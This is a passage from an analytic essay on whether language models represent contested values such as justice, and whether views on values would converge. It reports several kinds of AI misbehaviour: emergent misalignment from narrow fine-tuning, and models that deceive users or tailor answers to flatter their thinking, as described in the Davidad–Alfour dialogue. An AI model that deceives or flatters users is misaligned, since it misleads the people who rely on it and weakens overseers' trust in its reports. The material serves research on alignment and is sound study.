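More importantly, the answer keys record what people say, so a human simulator would do very well on them. When Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-3 on Justice and Deontology, they even asked it whether "most people" would find a statement reasonable. On factual questions, common misconceptions help to expose a human simulator. ETHICS has no equivalent, because its labels come from popular opinion and the researchers removed examples on which workers disagreed. If most people are wrong about a moral question, a model that gave the right answer would lose points.

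So these experiments count against premise 3 only if that premise denies that models have a suitable latent for clear cases of justice or wrongdoing. They do not show that models have one for the cases that people with different conceptions of justice or wrongdoing disagree about.

### Dilemmas that divide people

Hendrycks and colleagues also collected about 1,000 forum stories of the kind ETHICS leaves out, on which 40 to 60 per cent of voters chose the same verdict. They tested whether a model's uncertainty could distinguish these from clear cases. The best of three models had an AUROC of only 0.69, and the other two were below 0.60. A model that had learned only the part of a moral concept that people agree on should be unsure about disputed cases, but these models were often as confident about them as about clear ones.

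Those models date from 2020 or earlier. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) tested ten newer models, released up to early 2025, on a new Moral Dilemma Dataset. They collected posts from the same Reddit forum and kept all the replies instead of only the majority verdict. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each post as a neutral third-person account, to keep the tested models from recognising posts they had read in training and from siding with the narrator. They discarded any rewritten post that GPT-4o-mini still recognised as forum content, which left 1,618 dilemmas with about 32 human judgments each.

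With the original posts, the models' verdicts were close to people's when more than 90 per cent of people supported the narrator, but much further away when more than 90 per cent were against. With the rewritten posts, the models did about equally well in both cases. A person's view in the prompt had displaced an answer that the models could otherwise give, as the professor's opinion did in the tests of factual truth.

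Russo and colleagues prompted each model as many times as there were human judgments on a dilemma. They then compared the share of "acceptable" verdicts:

$$\Delta = \big|P_{\text{human}}(\text{acceptable}) - P_{\text{model}}(\text{acceptable})\big|.$$

They also sorted the dilemmas into five bands of nearly equal size by the share of people who gave the majority verdict, from 0.5–0.6 up to 0.9–1.0. The models came close to people in the top band. In the bottom band, the average gap was about 0.34 for the GPT models and 0.3 for a "council" that pooled answers from all the models. Across all the dilemmas, the gap was 0.25 for the GPT models and 0.22 for the council.

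Part of this pattern follows from the measure. Suppose a model always gives the majority verdict. Its gap is 0.05 when 95 per cent of people agree with that verdict and 0.45 when 55 per cent do. If we take the midpoint of each band, its gap would average 0.25 over the whole dataset, the same as the GPT models. So the growing gap is not evidence that models understand disputed dilemmas less well. A thoughtful person with a settled opinion would also give the same verdict all 32 times, and would have a gap of about 0.45 or 0.55 in the bottom band.

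The measure tests whether a model reproduces the range of human opinion, but it cannot show whether the model applies one conception well. It does show that the models' default answers represent only part of that range. Their reasons were also less varied than people's. Russo and colleagues sorted the values in the explanations into 60 kinds. The models' ten most common kinds made up 82 per cent of their mentions, while people's ten most common made up only 35 per cent of theirs. Nine of the ten were the same for both groups. Justice was on both lists, with 3.6 per cent of the models' mentions and 2.2 per cent of people's.

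Russo and colleagues then tried to widen the range. For each answer, they gave the model a different profile of values, drawn at random from those people tend to mention on that topic. A profile might put most weight on loyalty or on privacy. The average gap fell from the council's 22 percentage points to 8. It fell from 31 points to 5 in the bottom band, and from 24 to 11 on 300 new dilemmas.

Random profiles could reduce the gap in the bottom band just by making the answers more varied, since a model that tossed a coin would do well there. But such a model would do badly where most people agree, so it could not achieve an average of 8 points over all the bands. Profiles based on the few broad categories of Moral Foundations Theory gave no improvement, which also suggests that the content of the profiles mattered. The figure of 5 points still looks too good, because the share of heads in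 32 tosses of a fair coin is about 7 points away from a half on average. Even a model that matched public opinion perfectly should usually miss by more than 5.

If the main result holds, the models can apply values that they rarely mention by default. They would then have other, less salient ways of judging a dilemma, and a supervisor might be able to select one of them through labels. Russo and colleagues instead described the values in the prompt, which is easier than conveying them through labels.

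### Values or surface features

A model that learns from someone's choices has to work out which feature of the options the person cares about. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) built the *Deep Value Benchmark* to test what models infer when a value and a superficial feature explain the choices equally well. In their example, a patient always chooses doctors who take time to explain the options, and these doctors all happen to practise family medicine. A good assistant should recommend other doctors who explain things well, but it might recommend any family doctor.

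In each trial, a model reads up to 40 choices that one user made between AI assistants. For example, the user might always prefer a formal assistant that avoids harm to an informal one that is just. The model then predicts whether the user would choose an informal assistant that avoids harm or a formal one that is just. The first answer follows the value, and the second follows the writing style. The values included justice, keeping promises, tradition and security.

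Nine models from the GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 and Llama 3 families followed the underlying value in only 30 per cent of trials on average. Every model scored below 50 per cent, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Telling the models to follow the underlying value raised the rate to 33 per cent. Asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25 per cent, apparently because they often mentioned the surface features in their reasoning.

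This does not mean that 70 per cent of the predictions were mistakes, because all the choices the model read fit both explanations. More such choices should not change the odds between the two explanations, just as more labels would not help on cases where rival conceptions of justice agree. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that the rate barely changed, from 31 per cent with the fewest examples to 30 per cent with 40.

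When the researchers told the models which value a user held, the models were good at picking the matching option, so they did represent the values. The models' low rate of 30 per cent when inferring the value from the choices alone therefore measures salience. People who were told the value chose correctly 91 per cent of the time, but the researchers did not ask people to infer it from the choices alone, so there is no human score to compare with the 30 per cent.

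If we treat 30 per cent as the prior probability of the value and again assume 20 per cent noise, a single choice that followed the value against the style would raise that probability to about 63 per cent. Ashkinaze and colleagues did not try such examples. They put their examples in a prompt, and fine-tuning on thousands of labels may give different results.

In weak supervision, labels for "just" could also track surface features of the text. If a supervisor's examples of just decisions come mostly from formal court rulings, and the unjust ones from angry news stories, a student may learn to associate justice with formal language.

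### A test on disputed cases

None of these studies trained a strong model on a weak supervisor's labels and then scored it only on disputed cases, against more than one conception. Such an experiment would test premise 3 more directly. It could have four steps:

1. Collect cases on which conceptions of justice conflict, such as divisions of money, work or medical treatment.
2. Recruit separate panels of people who believe in need, contribution and equal shares. Have each panel label every case twice, to measure how often its members change their minds, and use its majority verdicts as the answer key for that conception.
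3. For each conception, run the usual weak-to-strong design with a small supervisor and a large student, using the panel's labels as the trusted answers.
4. Score every model on new disputed cases, using all three answer keys.

The supervisors have to hold opposing conceptions, because a single supervisor could give a misleading result. Take only need and contribution, and suppose they give opposite verdicts on 100 test cases. Each supervisor gets 65 right by its own panel's key, and each ceiling model gets 90. The student might then behave in one of three ways:

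| What the student does | PGR with the need supervisor | PGR with the contribution supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Learns the supervisor's conception and gets 80 right | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Copies the supervisor, mistakes included | 0 | 0 |
| Falls back on contribution, getting 40 right under the need supervisor and 85 under the other | −1.0 | 0.8 |

A researcher who used only the contribution supervisor would find the highest PGR in the third case, where the student mostly ignored the supervisor's labels. Testing the large model without labels would also help by showing which conception it uses by default.

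If students behaved as in the first row, premise 3 would be false in the sense that matters for elicitation, because weak labels would have picked out a conception of a contested value and the student would have applied it better than its supervisor did. If students only copied their supervisors or fell back on a default, the premise would look stronger, particularly if the same models recovered most of the gap on factual questions of similar difficulty.

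Existing datasets could supply some of the cases, including the divided forum stories from ETHICS and the bottom band of the Moral Dilemma Dataset. *PluriHarms* (2026), a benchmark for the full range of human judgments about harm from AI, may be another source. It notes that earlier researchers collected ratings from varied groups of people but did not systematically look for cases likely to divide them. The panels would still have to label the cases themselves, because a divided vote does not reveal which conception each voter holds, and two people may disagree about a family quarrel because they imagine the missing details differently.

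The panels may be the hardest part of the experiment. People who all say they prioritize need may disagree about whether a sick adult needs a treatment more than a hungry child needs a meal. If a panel's members agree with one another on disputed cases no more often than they agree with people outside it, their majority verdicts will not represent a shared conception. The experiment would then have no meaningful ceiling for that panel, and a low PGR would be weak evidence about what the model represents.

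## Whether models hold one conception of a value or many

Until someone runs that experiment, the best evidence on premise 3 comes from what models already represent. *LLMs grasp morality in concept* (Pock, Ye and Moore, 2023) argues on philosophical grounds that a language model takes in all the meanings people give a word such as "fairness", including those that conflict. If so, a model should hold many conceptions of a contested value. But it might have one settled conception, or only a general sense of good and bad that it applies to everything.

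### The same questions for different groups

One way to test whether a model holds one conception of a value or many is to ask it the same questions on behalf of different groups. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) did this in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, using Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which searches for the labels that best predict one another. They ran ICM separately for each persona, a group whose views the model has to express. The personas included 13 countries in GlobalOpinionQA, a survey dataset, and Democrats, Republicans and Independents in OpinionQA, a US dataset.

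Each survey item was a claim about a group, for example that most people in Brazil would say women should have equal rights with men. The pretrained version of Llama 3.1 70B labeled these claims true or false through ICM, without human help. The chat version then judged new claims about the same group, with a description of the persona and the labeled claims as examples in its prompt. For comparison, Mahbub and colleagues also gave it the same examples with correct labels from the surveys.

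ICM's labels worked as well as the correct ones. On GlobalOpinionQA, accuracy on new claims was 71.7 per cent with ICM's labels and 71.2 per cent with correct labels. On OpinionQA, it was 81.9 per cent with ICM's labels and 81.0 per cent with correct labels. Without any examples, the chat model scored 63.9 and 69.5 per cent respectively.

Mahbub and colleagues also altered ICM's labels at random to produce sets that were equally accurate but less coherent. They report that these did about eight points worse on both datasets, although their detailed results for GlobalOpinionQA show 67.0 per cent, a loss of less than five points. The altered labels probably did worse because ICM's mistakes are the model's own. If the model wrongly predicts that Brazilians hold some opinion, a label with that mistake fits the rest of its conception of Brazilians and does little further harm, whereas a random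 mistake contradicts the examples around it. The examples therefore seem to work mainly by indicating which of its existing conceptions of a group the model should use.

Nigeria, Russia and US Independents showed no significant gain over the chat model without examples, and accuracy for Brazil fell. Nigerian opinion may be scarce in the training text. Many Independents, by contrast, share little beyond not belonging to either party. A survey can still find a majority answer among them on every question, but those answers may not form a viewpoint that a latent could track.

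Mahbub and colleagues fixed four of the labels for Nigeria at the correct survey answers, choosing questions on which ICM was least confident, and ran ICM again. Accuracy rose by more than 30 points, to 70 per cent. When they chose the questions at random, accuracy was 42 per cent. Four answers contain very little information about Nigeria, so the model probably represented Nigerian opinion more accurately than ICM had found on its own. In that case the latent was present but not salient. But all these runs used the same random seed, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

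### What a survey can show

These results suggest that the model has many latents, one for each well-documented viewpoint, but accuracy alone doesn't rule out a single set of opinions. ICM correctly labelled 89 per cent of the claims about Democrats and 90 per cent of those about Republicans. A model that ignored party could average 90 per cent if the two majorities disagreed on only a fifth of the questions, because it would be wrong about one party on each disputed question and right about both on the rest. A direct check would be to give the model the Democrats' labels and ask it about Republicans. If accuracy barely fell, the labels would not be conveying a party's viewpoint.

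A second difficulty would remain even if the model's predictions were more accurate. Whether most Republicans would give a certain answer is a factual question that a survey can settle. A sociologist who thinks that goods should go to those in need can correctly predict that a particular group would disagree. So a model that predicts the group's answers may have a latent only for what the group says, which would make it a human simulator for that group.

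Such a latent could still be useful for elicitation. For example, a law student's labels could pick out the latent for a constitutional court's idea of fairness. But the survey cannot test whether the model applies a group's principles better than the group does. Suppose most members of a party believe in equal treatment but make an exception for their own region. The answer key includes the exception, so a model that applied the principle consistently would lose points.

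Mahbub and colleagues always named the group in the prompt. A student given only weak labels would have to infer which group's view to learn.

### Political perspective in the activations

Probes can show whether a model represents political viewpoints in an organized way. In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) asked three 7-billion-parameter models to write statements as each of 552 US politicians. They recorded the activations just before each statement began and trained probes to predict where the politician falls on a liberal–conservative scale based on voting records. They fitted a separate probe to each attention head, a component that brings information from earlier in the text to the current position.

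In each model, the best probe ranked unseen politicians with a correlation of about 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. Probes trained on randomly shuffled scores reached only about 0.15. The same probes trained on politicians also ranked 400 news outlets from left to right, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.80. When Kim and colleagues shifted the activations along the probes' directions, the models' essays on subjects such as abortion and immigration moved to the left or right.

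But part of the probes' success comes from the politicians' names. Nourji (2026), in *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, asked models only to spell US politicians' names backwards, and probes trained on those activations still predicted ideology with correlations between 0.68 and 0.77. The models had apparently retrieved the politicians' affiliations though the task had nothing to do with politics.

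Nourji also applied the method to 695 members of the European Parliament who served between 1999 and 2004. The best correlations were 0.42 to 0.67, compared with 0.83 to 0.88 for the US Congress that Kim and colleagues had studied. Results for US politicians from the same period as the Europeans were almost as good as those for the later Congress, so the earlier period does not explain the difference. Perhaps the models' training data contained less about the Europeans. Most of the attention heads that worked best for one legislature also worked best for the other, which suggests that the models represent left and right in similar places for both.

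However, the same left-wing or right-wing position can rest on different conceptions of justice. One person may oppose a tax because they think people deserve to keep what they earn, and another because they think it would leave the poor worse off. A probe could classify both positions as conservative, although the first appeals to contribution and the second to need. Hu, Yang and colleagues warn in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* that a single political axis can confuse distinct concepts, and they study several dimensions instead. In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang tested whether steering along the liberal–conservative direction affects other political tasks. According to Nourji, the steering affected how models detect political bias but not how they simulate voting.

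### How a persona changes what counts as good

A model might represent many viewpoints and still judge them all by one standard. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, provide the best evidence against this. They told models to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican and measured how the relations between concepts changed.

Their main tests used Llama 3.1 8B with no persona, a liberal persona or a conservative persona. In each case, they found one direction in the activations that runs from "bad" to "good" and another from "conservative" to "liberal", then placed about 9,500 common words along both. With no persona, the words' positions on the two directions were almost uncorrelated (0.02). Words closer to "liberal" were also closer to "good" under the liberal persona (a correlation of 0.75), as were words closer to "conservative" under the conservative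 persona (0.79).

This change could reflect only loyalty to a party's name, but some of the others were closer to disputes about justice. The direction from "individual" to "collective" partly aligned with the direction from "bad" to "good" under the liberal persona, but was almost unrelated to it under the conservative persona.

Kozlowski and colleagues then trained probes to distinguish acceptable from unacceptable actions, using only uncontroversial examples and no persona. In one pair of examples, an employee either truthfully reports being sick or lies about being sick to avoid work. Three kinds of probe were about 99 per cent accurate on new examples of this sort, and their accuracy remained high under both personas.

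On controversial subjects such as abortion and gun ownership, the same probes gave opposite readings under the liberal and conservative personas. For actions that conservatives were expected to endorse, the median probability of "acceptable" ranged across probes from 3 to 21 per cent under the liberal persona and from 67 to 97 per cent under the conservative one. The expectations about which side would endorse each action came from GPT-5-mini rather than a survey, but errors in them seem unlikely to explain such a large reversal.

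These results resemble the distinction between a concept and its conceptions, since the model's judgment of clear cases hardly depends on whose view it expresses, while its judgment of disputed cases does. A morality probe that passes every test on clear cases may therefore report the verdict of whichever persona is active when a case is disputed. The persona need not be explicit. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) found that on disputes between countries with different languages, models tend to support the side whose language the prompt uses.

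Factual truth was only somewhat more stable. Truth probes also shifted with the persona on controversial claims, such as whether there was massive fraud in the 2020 US election. But even under the conservative persona, the probes still classified as untrue many claims that conservatives might endorse, and the model itself rarely denied climate change. This may be because evidence limits what even a partisan model will assert, or because many conservatives do not hold those views.

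Separately trained models changed in much the same way. Kozlowski and colleagues measured how closely each pair of 33 such directions aligned, subtracted the conservative results from the liberal ones, and compared these differences between eight models from four families. The differences correlated at 0.84 on average. They also correlated at 0.64 on average with the differences between two simple word models, one trained on liberal texts and the other on conservative texts. So the models converge on how liberals and conservatives write, not on which side is right.

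### One ranking for everything

There is some evidence for a more unified picture. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500. The outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. If a model's choices follow a single ranking, a number for each outcome, its utility, should predict them. Mazeika and colleagues allowed for inconsistent choices by giving each outcome an average utility $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$. To find how often the model should choose $x$ over $y$, they divide the difference between the two averages by the combined spread,

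$$z = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}},$$

and convert $z$ into a probability with the cumulative normal distribution. If $x$ has an average utility one unit higher than $y$ and both variances are 1, the model should choose $x$ about 76 per cent of the time.

This formula predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also had fewer cycles, in which a model chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the rate for the largest models was below 1 per cent. Linear probes predicted the utilities from the activations, and were more accurate in larger models.

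A consistent ranking is not necessarily a conception of justice. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They note that the same model may deny valuing one country's people above another's if asked directly, and hardly anyone would defend that ratio as a principle. The ranking also describes only the model's default behaviour. A model could rank outcomes consistently by default and, as the persona experiments show, judge them differently when it takes on another viewpoint.

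A model that is consistent over a fixed list of outcomes may also be inconsistent on new cases. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this at the Machine Intelligence Normative Theory Lab (MINT). They wrote a ladder of three better and three worse versions for each of 100 of the original outcomes. In one ladder, a person's ten minutes of happiness ranges from a faint flicker of contentment to the most intense joy of their life. A model that chooses mild happiness for a person over saving an alligator should also choose intense happiness over saving the alligator.

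When a model compared two steps of a ladder directly, it chose the better one 97.3 per cent of the time on average. Ajayi and colleagues then compared all seven steps with each of 30 fixed alternatives, such as the alligator. The rate at which the model chose the ladder's outcome should never fall from one step to the next. On average, this held in only 59.5 per cent of comparisons.

This test is strict, since one small dip among six steps counts as a failure. If the steps were independent, a model that avoided a dip 92 per cent of the time at each step would pass about 60 per cent of comparisons. The test can also be lenient, because a model that always chooses the alligator passes every time. Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1 per cent with reasoning turned on, but its average choices changed little from the bottom of the ladder to the top.

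Ajayi and colleagues found no clear effect of size. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 Nano scored 25.3 per cent, the larger Mini 54.1 and the full model 41.3. Turning on reasoning raised all three scores, to 58.2, 74.3 and 58.6. These results do not directly contradict those of Mazeika and colleagues, who measured consistency over fixed outcomes in older models. Developers may also train small models to imitate larger ones, which would obscure any effect of size.

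Post-training, the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, seems to have a much larger effect. GLM-4.5 scored 10.1 per cent before post-training and 79.5 per cent after it. MINT's summary of the study, *Incoherent Values?*, calls this strong support for the view that a pretrained model is a mixture of many possible personas and that post-training selects among them.

That is plausible, but part of the difference may come from how the researchers measured it. They scored the pretrained model from the probabilities it gave to each answer, so even tiny dips could count against it. The post-trained models usually gave the same answer every time, which left less room for small dips. When the test was whether choices followed the general trend of the ladder, the pretrained GLM-4.5 did better than the post-trained one, at 87.4 per cent against 79.1. Its choices moved in the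 right direction overall, so the 10.1 per cent figure exaggerates how inconsistent they were.

Ajayi and colleagues also found the least coherence on religion and personal freedom, and suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training text. If they do, that would support the idea that models hold many conceptions of a contested value. But these results come from only one ladder for religion and three for personal freedom.

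### Narrow training with broad effects

The remaining possibility is that models have a general feature for good and bad. Evidence for this comes from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly elsewhere. In the original experiment, researchers trained models to write insecure code, and the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Later experiments found similar effects after training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports.

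One explanation is that all this training strengthens the same feature. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) recounts that earlier researchers extracted a "misalignment direction" from models trained on different bad data and found that most of these directions had a similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) notes that changing activations along such directions changes a model's behaviour. If this explanation is right, a model represents dangerous medical advice and reckless financial advice as bad in the same way.

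Li and colleagues show that the feature is less general than it first appeared. In one model, the similarity between the directions from medical and financial training was 0.77, but between those from medical advice and insecure code it was only −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made its behaviour worse. The broad effects were also limited, since across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the trained model gave more harmful answers to questions that the original model represented as similar to the training data.

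We could not use even a fully general feature for good and bad to decide who should get the flute. It could classify a bully taking the flute from all three children as bad. But some decent people would give it to Bob because he is the poorest, and others to Carla because she made it, so both options should score as good. If one scored slightly higher, we would need a reason to treat that as evidence about justice. The difference might only mean that people wrote more warmly about generosity than about reward for work in the training text.

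Another result from Li and colleagues suggests that such a feature may be crude. The directions from training on bad medical advice and on unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, had a similarity of 0.80. The two datasets share a conversational format, which may explain some of the similarity. But if the direction groups dangerous advice with odd taste in music, it is unlikely to distinguish two respectable conceptions of justice. The persona experiments suggest the same, because the direction for "good" did separate the sides of disputed questions, but which side it marked as good depended on the persona.

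### Presence, convergence and salience

The evidence supports different grades for three things that one might call a latent for a contested value:

| | Present | Convergent | Salient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cases that all sides agree on | Yes | Probably | Usually |
| The viewpoint of a well-documented group | Yes | Probably, for US liberals and conservatives | Depends on the prompt and on post-training |
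| The correct conception, if there is one | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |

The middle row matters most for premise 3. Its grades come mainly from political parties and countries, and it is only a reasonable guess that they apply to conceptions such as need and contribution. Models have been trained on many arguments for both, but researchers can find and survey party members more easily than people who consistently believe in one principle.

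Viewpoints also differ in salience. Mahbub and colleagues asked a model open-ended political questions and used a language model to rate, on a scale up to 5, how well the answers represented each group. When they named the group but gave no examples, the answers scored 4.75 for Democrats and 2.80 for Republicans. Examples selected by ICM raised the Republican score to 3.88 and left the Democratic score almost unchanged. The model could therefore represent Republicans better than it did when given only the group's name. A weak supervisor with a less salient viewpoint would probably need more labels, or better-chosen ones, than one whose views are close to the model's default.

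Premise 3 is therefore too strong if it means that models have no latent that labels about justice could identify. They have several candidates, and separately trained models probably share some of them. The premise still holds if it means only that no known latent tracks what justice requires independently of whose viewpoint the model has taken. Models do have a latent that comes close to doing this for simple facts, because every persona that can add gives the same answer to a sum.

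## Whether views on values would converge

A model trained on everything people had written about the age of the Earth by 1800 would have represented many opinions but no good estimate. Scientists later found the answer and came to agree on it. If views on justice would also converge, given enough time and argument, then premise 3 may describe only the present, and capable models might reach the answer before people do. But people can agree without having discovered anything, so it matters why they would agree.

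### Agreement because of how things are

Williams accepted that people might one day agree about ethics. His argument is about why they would:

1. In science, investigators could converge on an answer, and the best explanation of this would include the fact that the answer describes how things are.
2. In ethics, at a high level of generality, no convergence could have that kind of explanation.
3. So even if everyone came to agree about ethics, how things are would not have led them to agree.

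Williams makes premise 1 more concrete by describing an "absolute conception" of the world that any investigators could reach, even if they were very different from us. "Grass is green" is true but would not be part of this conception, because "green" depends on human eyes. The conception should also help explain how we came to have it, as evolutionary biology and neuroscience have begun to do.

Premise 2 allows for local agreement about thick concepts such as cowardice, since the facts guide their use. Agreement is harder when people ask whether they should use those concepts at all. Williams makes a comparison with color vision, where a scientific account explains why we see grass as green and also shows that vision reliably helps us find our way around the physical world. A social scientist could similarly explain how a society's ethical concepts help its members get along in that society.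 But nearly any society's concepts do this, so the explanation doesn't show that this society has a good way of life. To judge that, people need very general concepts such as "right", and the facts guide the use of those concepts much less.

Williams left open one way for ethical views to converge, in which facts about human nature show that a certain kind of life is best for human beings. People would then converge mainly in how they lived and what they wanted, and shared ethical beliefs would follow. He doubted that human nature is definite enough for this, since Aristotle's list of virtues is so unlike any list we would write today.

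### Replies from Putnam and McDowell

Putnam, in *Objectivity and the Science/Ethics Distinction*, disputes premise 1. He sees no evidence that science is converging on a single theory. Newton's equations still describe gravity well under many conditions, but general relativity replaced his picture of what gravity is, and another theory may replace general relativity's picture. Scientists could keep finding better equations while their picture of the world kept changing.

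Putnam also thinks that "because that is how things are" explains nothing without a relation between our words and things that exist independently of us, a relation that physics doesn't describe. Putnam (2001), in *Reply to Bernard Williams' 'Philosophy as a Humanistic Discipline'*, applies this to the word "converge". Two investigators converge when they come to believe the same thing. If what they believe depends on how someone interprets them, as Putnam takes Williams to hold, then so does whether they have converged. Similarly, whether two sets of model activations match can depend on the similarity measure.

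These objections weaken the idea of a complete description from no perspective, but they do less to weaken the contrast between science and ethics, which is what matters for labels. If two laboratories measure the same gravitational field and get the same result, the field is part of the explanation, however a later theory describes it. To keep the contrast, Williams only needs to deny that anything plays the same role when two people agree about justice.

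Putnam's other objection is that ethical and factual beliefs depend on each other. The Aztecs sacrificed people because they believed that supernatural beings would otherwise be angry. On Putnam's reading, Williams lets us call that belief false but not call the way of life wrong, and Putnam sees no reason for the difference. He also says he has never known political opponents who agreed on the facts and disagreed only about values. This is a good reason to expect some moral disagreements to shrink as people correct their factual beliefs, but it is less relevant to the flute case, where nobody disputes the facts.

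McDowell (1988), in *Projection and Truth in Ethics*, replies to a different philosopher, Simon Blackburn, but his argument suggests another standard for discovery. If everyone came to prefer the same flavour of ice cream, they would agree without having found anything out. For McDowell, ethical agreement could be different if people reached it through good reasons rather than manipulation. This would not require values to act on us from outside, as a gravitational field acts on an instrument.

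McDowell compares values with what is funny. People also laugh from embarrassment, and we may be unable to say which laughter expresses amusement without mentioning that the person finds something funny. If so, neither the response nor the funniness is more basic than the other, and McDowell calls them siblings. He thinks we can likewise examine one ethical concept by using others, without stepping outside ethics.

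McDowell does not promise that this will succeed. He takes seriously Alasdair MacIntyre's view that moral argument today may amount to little more than manipulation. Williams raises the further difficulty that several bodies of ethical thought can each be consistent and still conflict. A believer in need and a believer in contribution could each spend years correcting their views from within and end up further apart. We could use McDowell's standard to judge whether an agreement counts as discovery, but it does not guarantee that good reasons would lead these two people to agree.

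### Agreement under better conditions

In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit claimed that people would have similar moral beliefs if they knew all the relevant facts, used the same concepts, reflected carefully on the arguments and were free from distorting influences. He also argued that the best versions of three rival theories, Kantian, contractualist and consequentialist, support the same principles.

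Many actual disagreements don't meet Parfit's conditions. A landlord who calls rent control unjust has money at stake and may also be wrong about how it affects the housing supply. But the claim that views would converge under those conditions becomes trivial if we treat continued disagreement as a sign of distortion. To test it, we would have to list the distorting influences in advance and then see whether people free from them agree.

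Parfit's combined theory also doesn't settle the old dispute. It requires principles that would make things go best if everyone followed them. Two people could accept this and still disagree about whether things go better when the poorest child has the flute or when the child who made it does.

### The evolutionary explanation

Even if Parfit is right that people would agree, their agreement may have the wrong cause. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) illustrates this with a pill that makes people believe baobab trees are native to Australia. Someone who learns that they took the pill no longer has a reason to hold the belief, though they should not conclude that it is false.

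The philosopher Sharon Street argued in 2006 that natural selection is like this pill. Dale and Saad summarize the argument roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection has shaped our values to a significant extent.
2. There is no reason to think that knowing moral truths would have helped our ancestors to reproduce.
3. So it is extremely unlikely that our values track moral truths.

Agreement would therefore be weaker evidence for Parfit's view. If everyone had taken the same pill, they would all agree about baobabs, and comparing their opinions would not reveal the mistake. Shared evolution could similarly lead people to agree, for example, that their own children have special importance, whether or not that is a moral truth.

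One response is to use evolutionary explanations against some values but not others. According to Dale and Saad, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution undermines egoistic values but not impartial concern for everyone. Other philosophers have tried to debunk our attachment to retribution or our preference for our own species. These arguments could supply part of the list of distorting influences that Parfit's claim requires. But they are controversial, and some critics object that the same reasoning would undermine too many other beliefs.

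Street concluded that moral facts depend on our attitudes. On this view, people can still be right or wrong about justice, but different moral facts might hold for creatures with a different evolutionary history. Agreement among humans would be evidence about justice for beings like us. This is close to the possibility Williams left open, that human nature could provide a basis for agreement on values.

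Dale and Saad think debunking arguments matter for AI because such arguments can reduce our confidence in any values a developer might choose. They do not assume that the arguments are sound. If the strongest version succeeded, nobody could even make a reasonable guess about which values to give an AI system. Telling the system to follow whatever moral theory is true would not help, because choosing that instruction is itself a value judgment and the argument applies to it too.

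An AI system might also apply debunking arguments to its own values, since it would know that people had shaped them. Hiding these arguments during training would probably fail, because a capable system could find them or work them out after deployment, and its values might then change. Dale and Saad therefore prefer systems that err towards changing their values too little in response, provided that people can correct them afterwards.

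### Have models found a natural concept of good?

In 2026, two AI safety researchers, Davidad and Gabriel Alfour, had a similar disagreement about language models. *Dialogue*, the unedited record of their conversation, concerns whether there is a "natural abstraction" of good, meaning a concept that capable learners tend to form because of how the world is. Natural latents are one attempt to define such abstractions precisely.

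Davidad believes that frontier models came to grasp such an abstraction somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. He thinks the most efficient way for a model to become capable is to learn nearly all human concepts and correct them by finding more coherent explanations, which improves its concept of good along with the others. Vals reports in *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions* that Davidad now thinks it unlikely that scaled-up language models would kill everyone.

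His main evidence is many conversations with models, in which he compares different versions and prompts. He thinks a very experienced user can get a good sense of a new model in about two hours, and that question-and-answer benchmarks do not capture a model's grasp of good at all. He also cites emergent misalignment as evidence that models can generalize norms to new contexts, so good training may spread as bad training does.

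Davidad concedes that models still often deceive their users. He compares them to a student who understands differentiation but makes mistakes in an exam, and he attributes much of the deception to reinforcement learning on coding tasks.

Alfour thinks neither people nor models have discovered a natural abstraction of good. Models often lie to him needlessly, and their answers about what to do change with the prompt. He also distrusts evidence from long conversations, because they change the person having them. Models tend to give answers that suit the user's way of thinking, so a user may become more confident without learning anything new. Davidad admits that he believed in a natural concept of good long before language models existed, and that talking to them restored his confidence in it.

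Alfour proposed abortion, eugenics and extreme concentrations of power as tests, since anyone who had discovered what good is should be able to say how to deal with them. Davidad answered that abortion has almost no moral weight in the first weeks of pregnancy but is extremely serious once the fetus could survive outside the womb. Alfour replied that for many people it has weight from the start, and that survival is an odd place to draw the line because most babies could not survive without their parents either. On eugenics, Davidad distinguished coercive programmes from voluntary ones, and programmes that shrink the gene pool from those that enlarge it. Alfour thought coercion mattered more than the effect on the gene pool, and that the main problem was how people could ever trust the criteria for choosing the genes of future generations.

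Alfour thinks it is wrong to create AI systems much more powerful than people, even if they might treat us well. Davidad agrees that a single dominant system would be bad, but he expects millions of copies, none with a great advantage over the others, and favours letting capabilities grow.

Davidad and Alfour's underlying disagreement is about what can count as a check on abstract beliefs. Davidad accepts coherence with other explanations. He expects that minds committed to exploring would eventually reach the same conclusions wherever they started, though perhaps not within a human lifetime. Alfour trusts reasoning only when it stays within one or two changes of something people can observe, and he points out that many great thinkers explored widely without converging.

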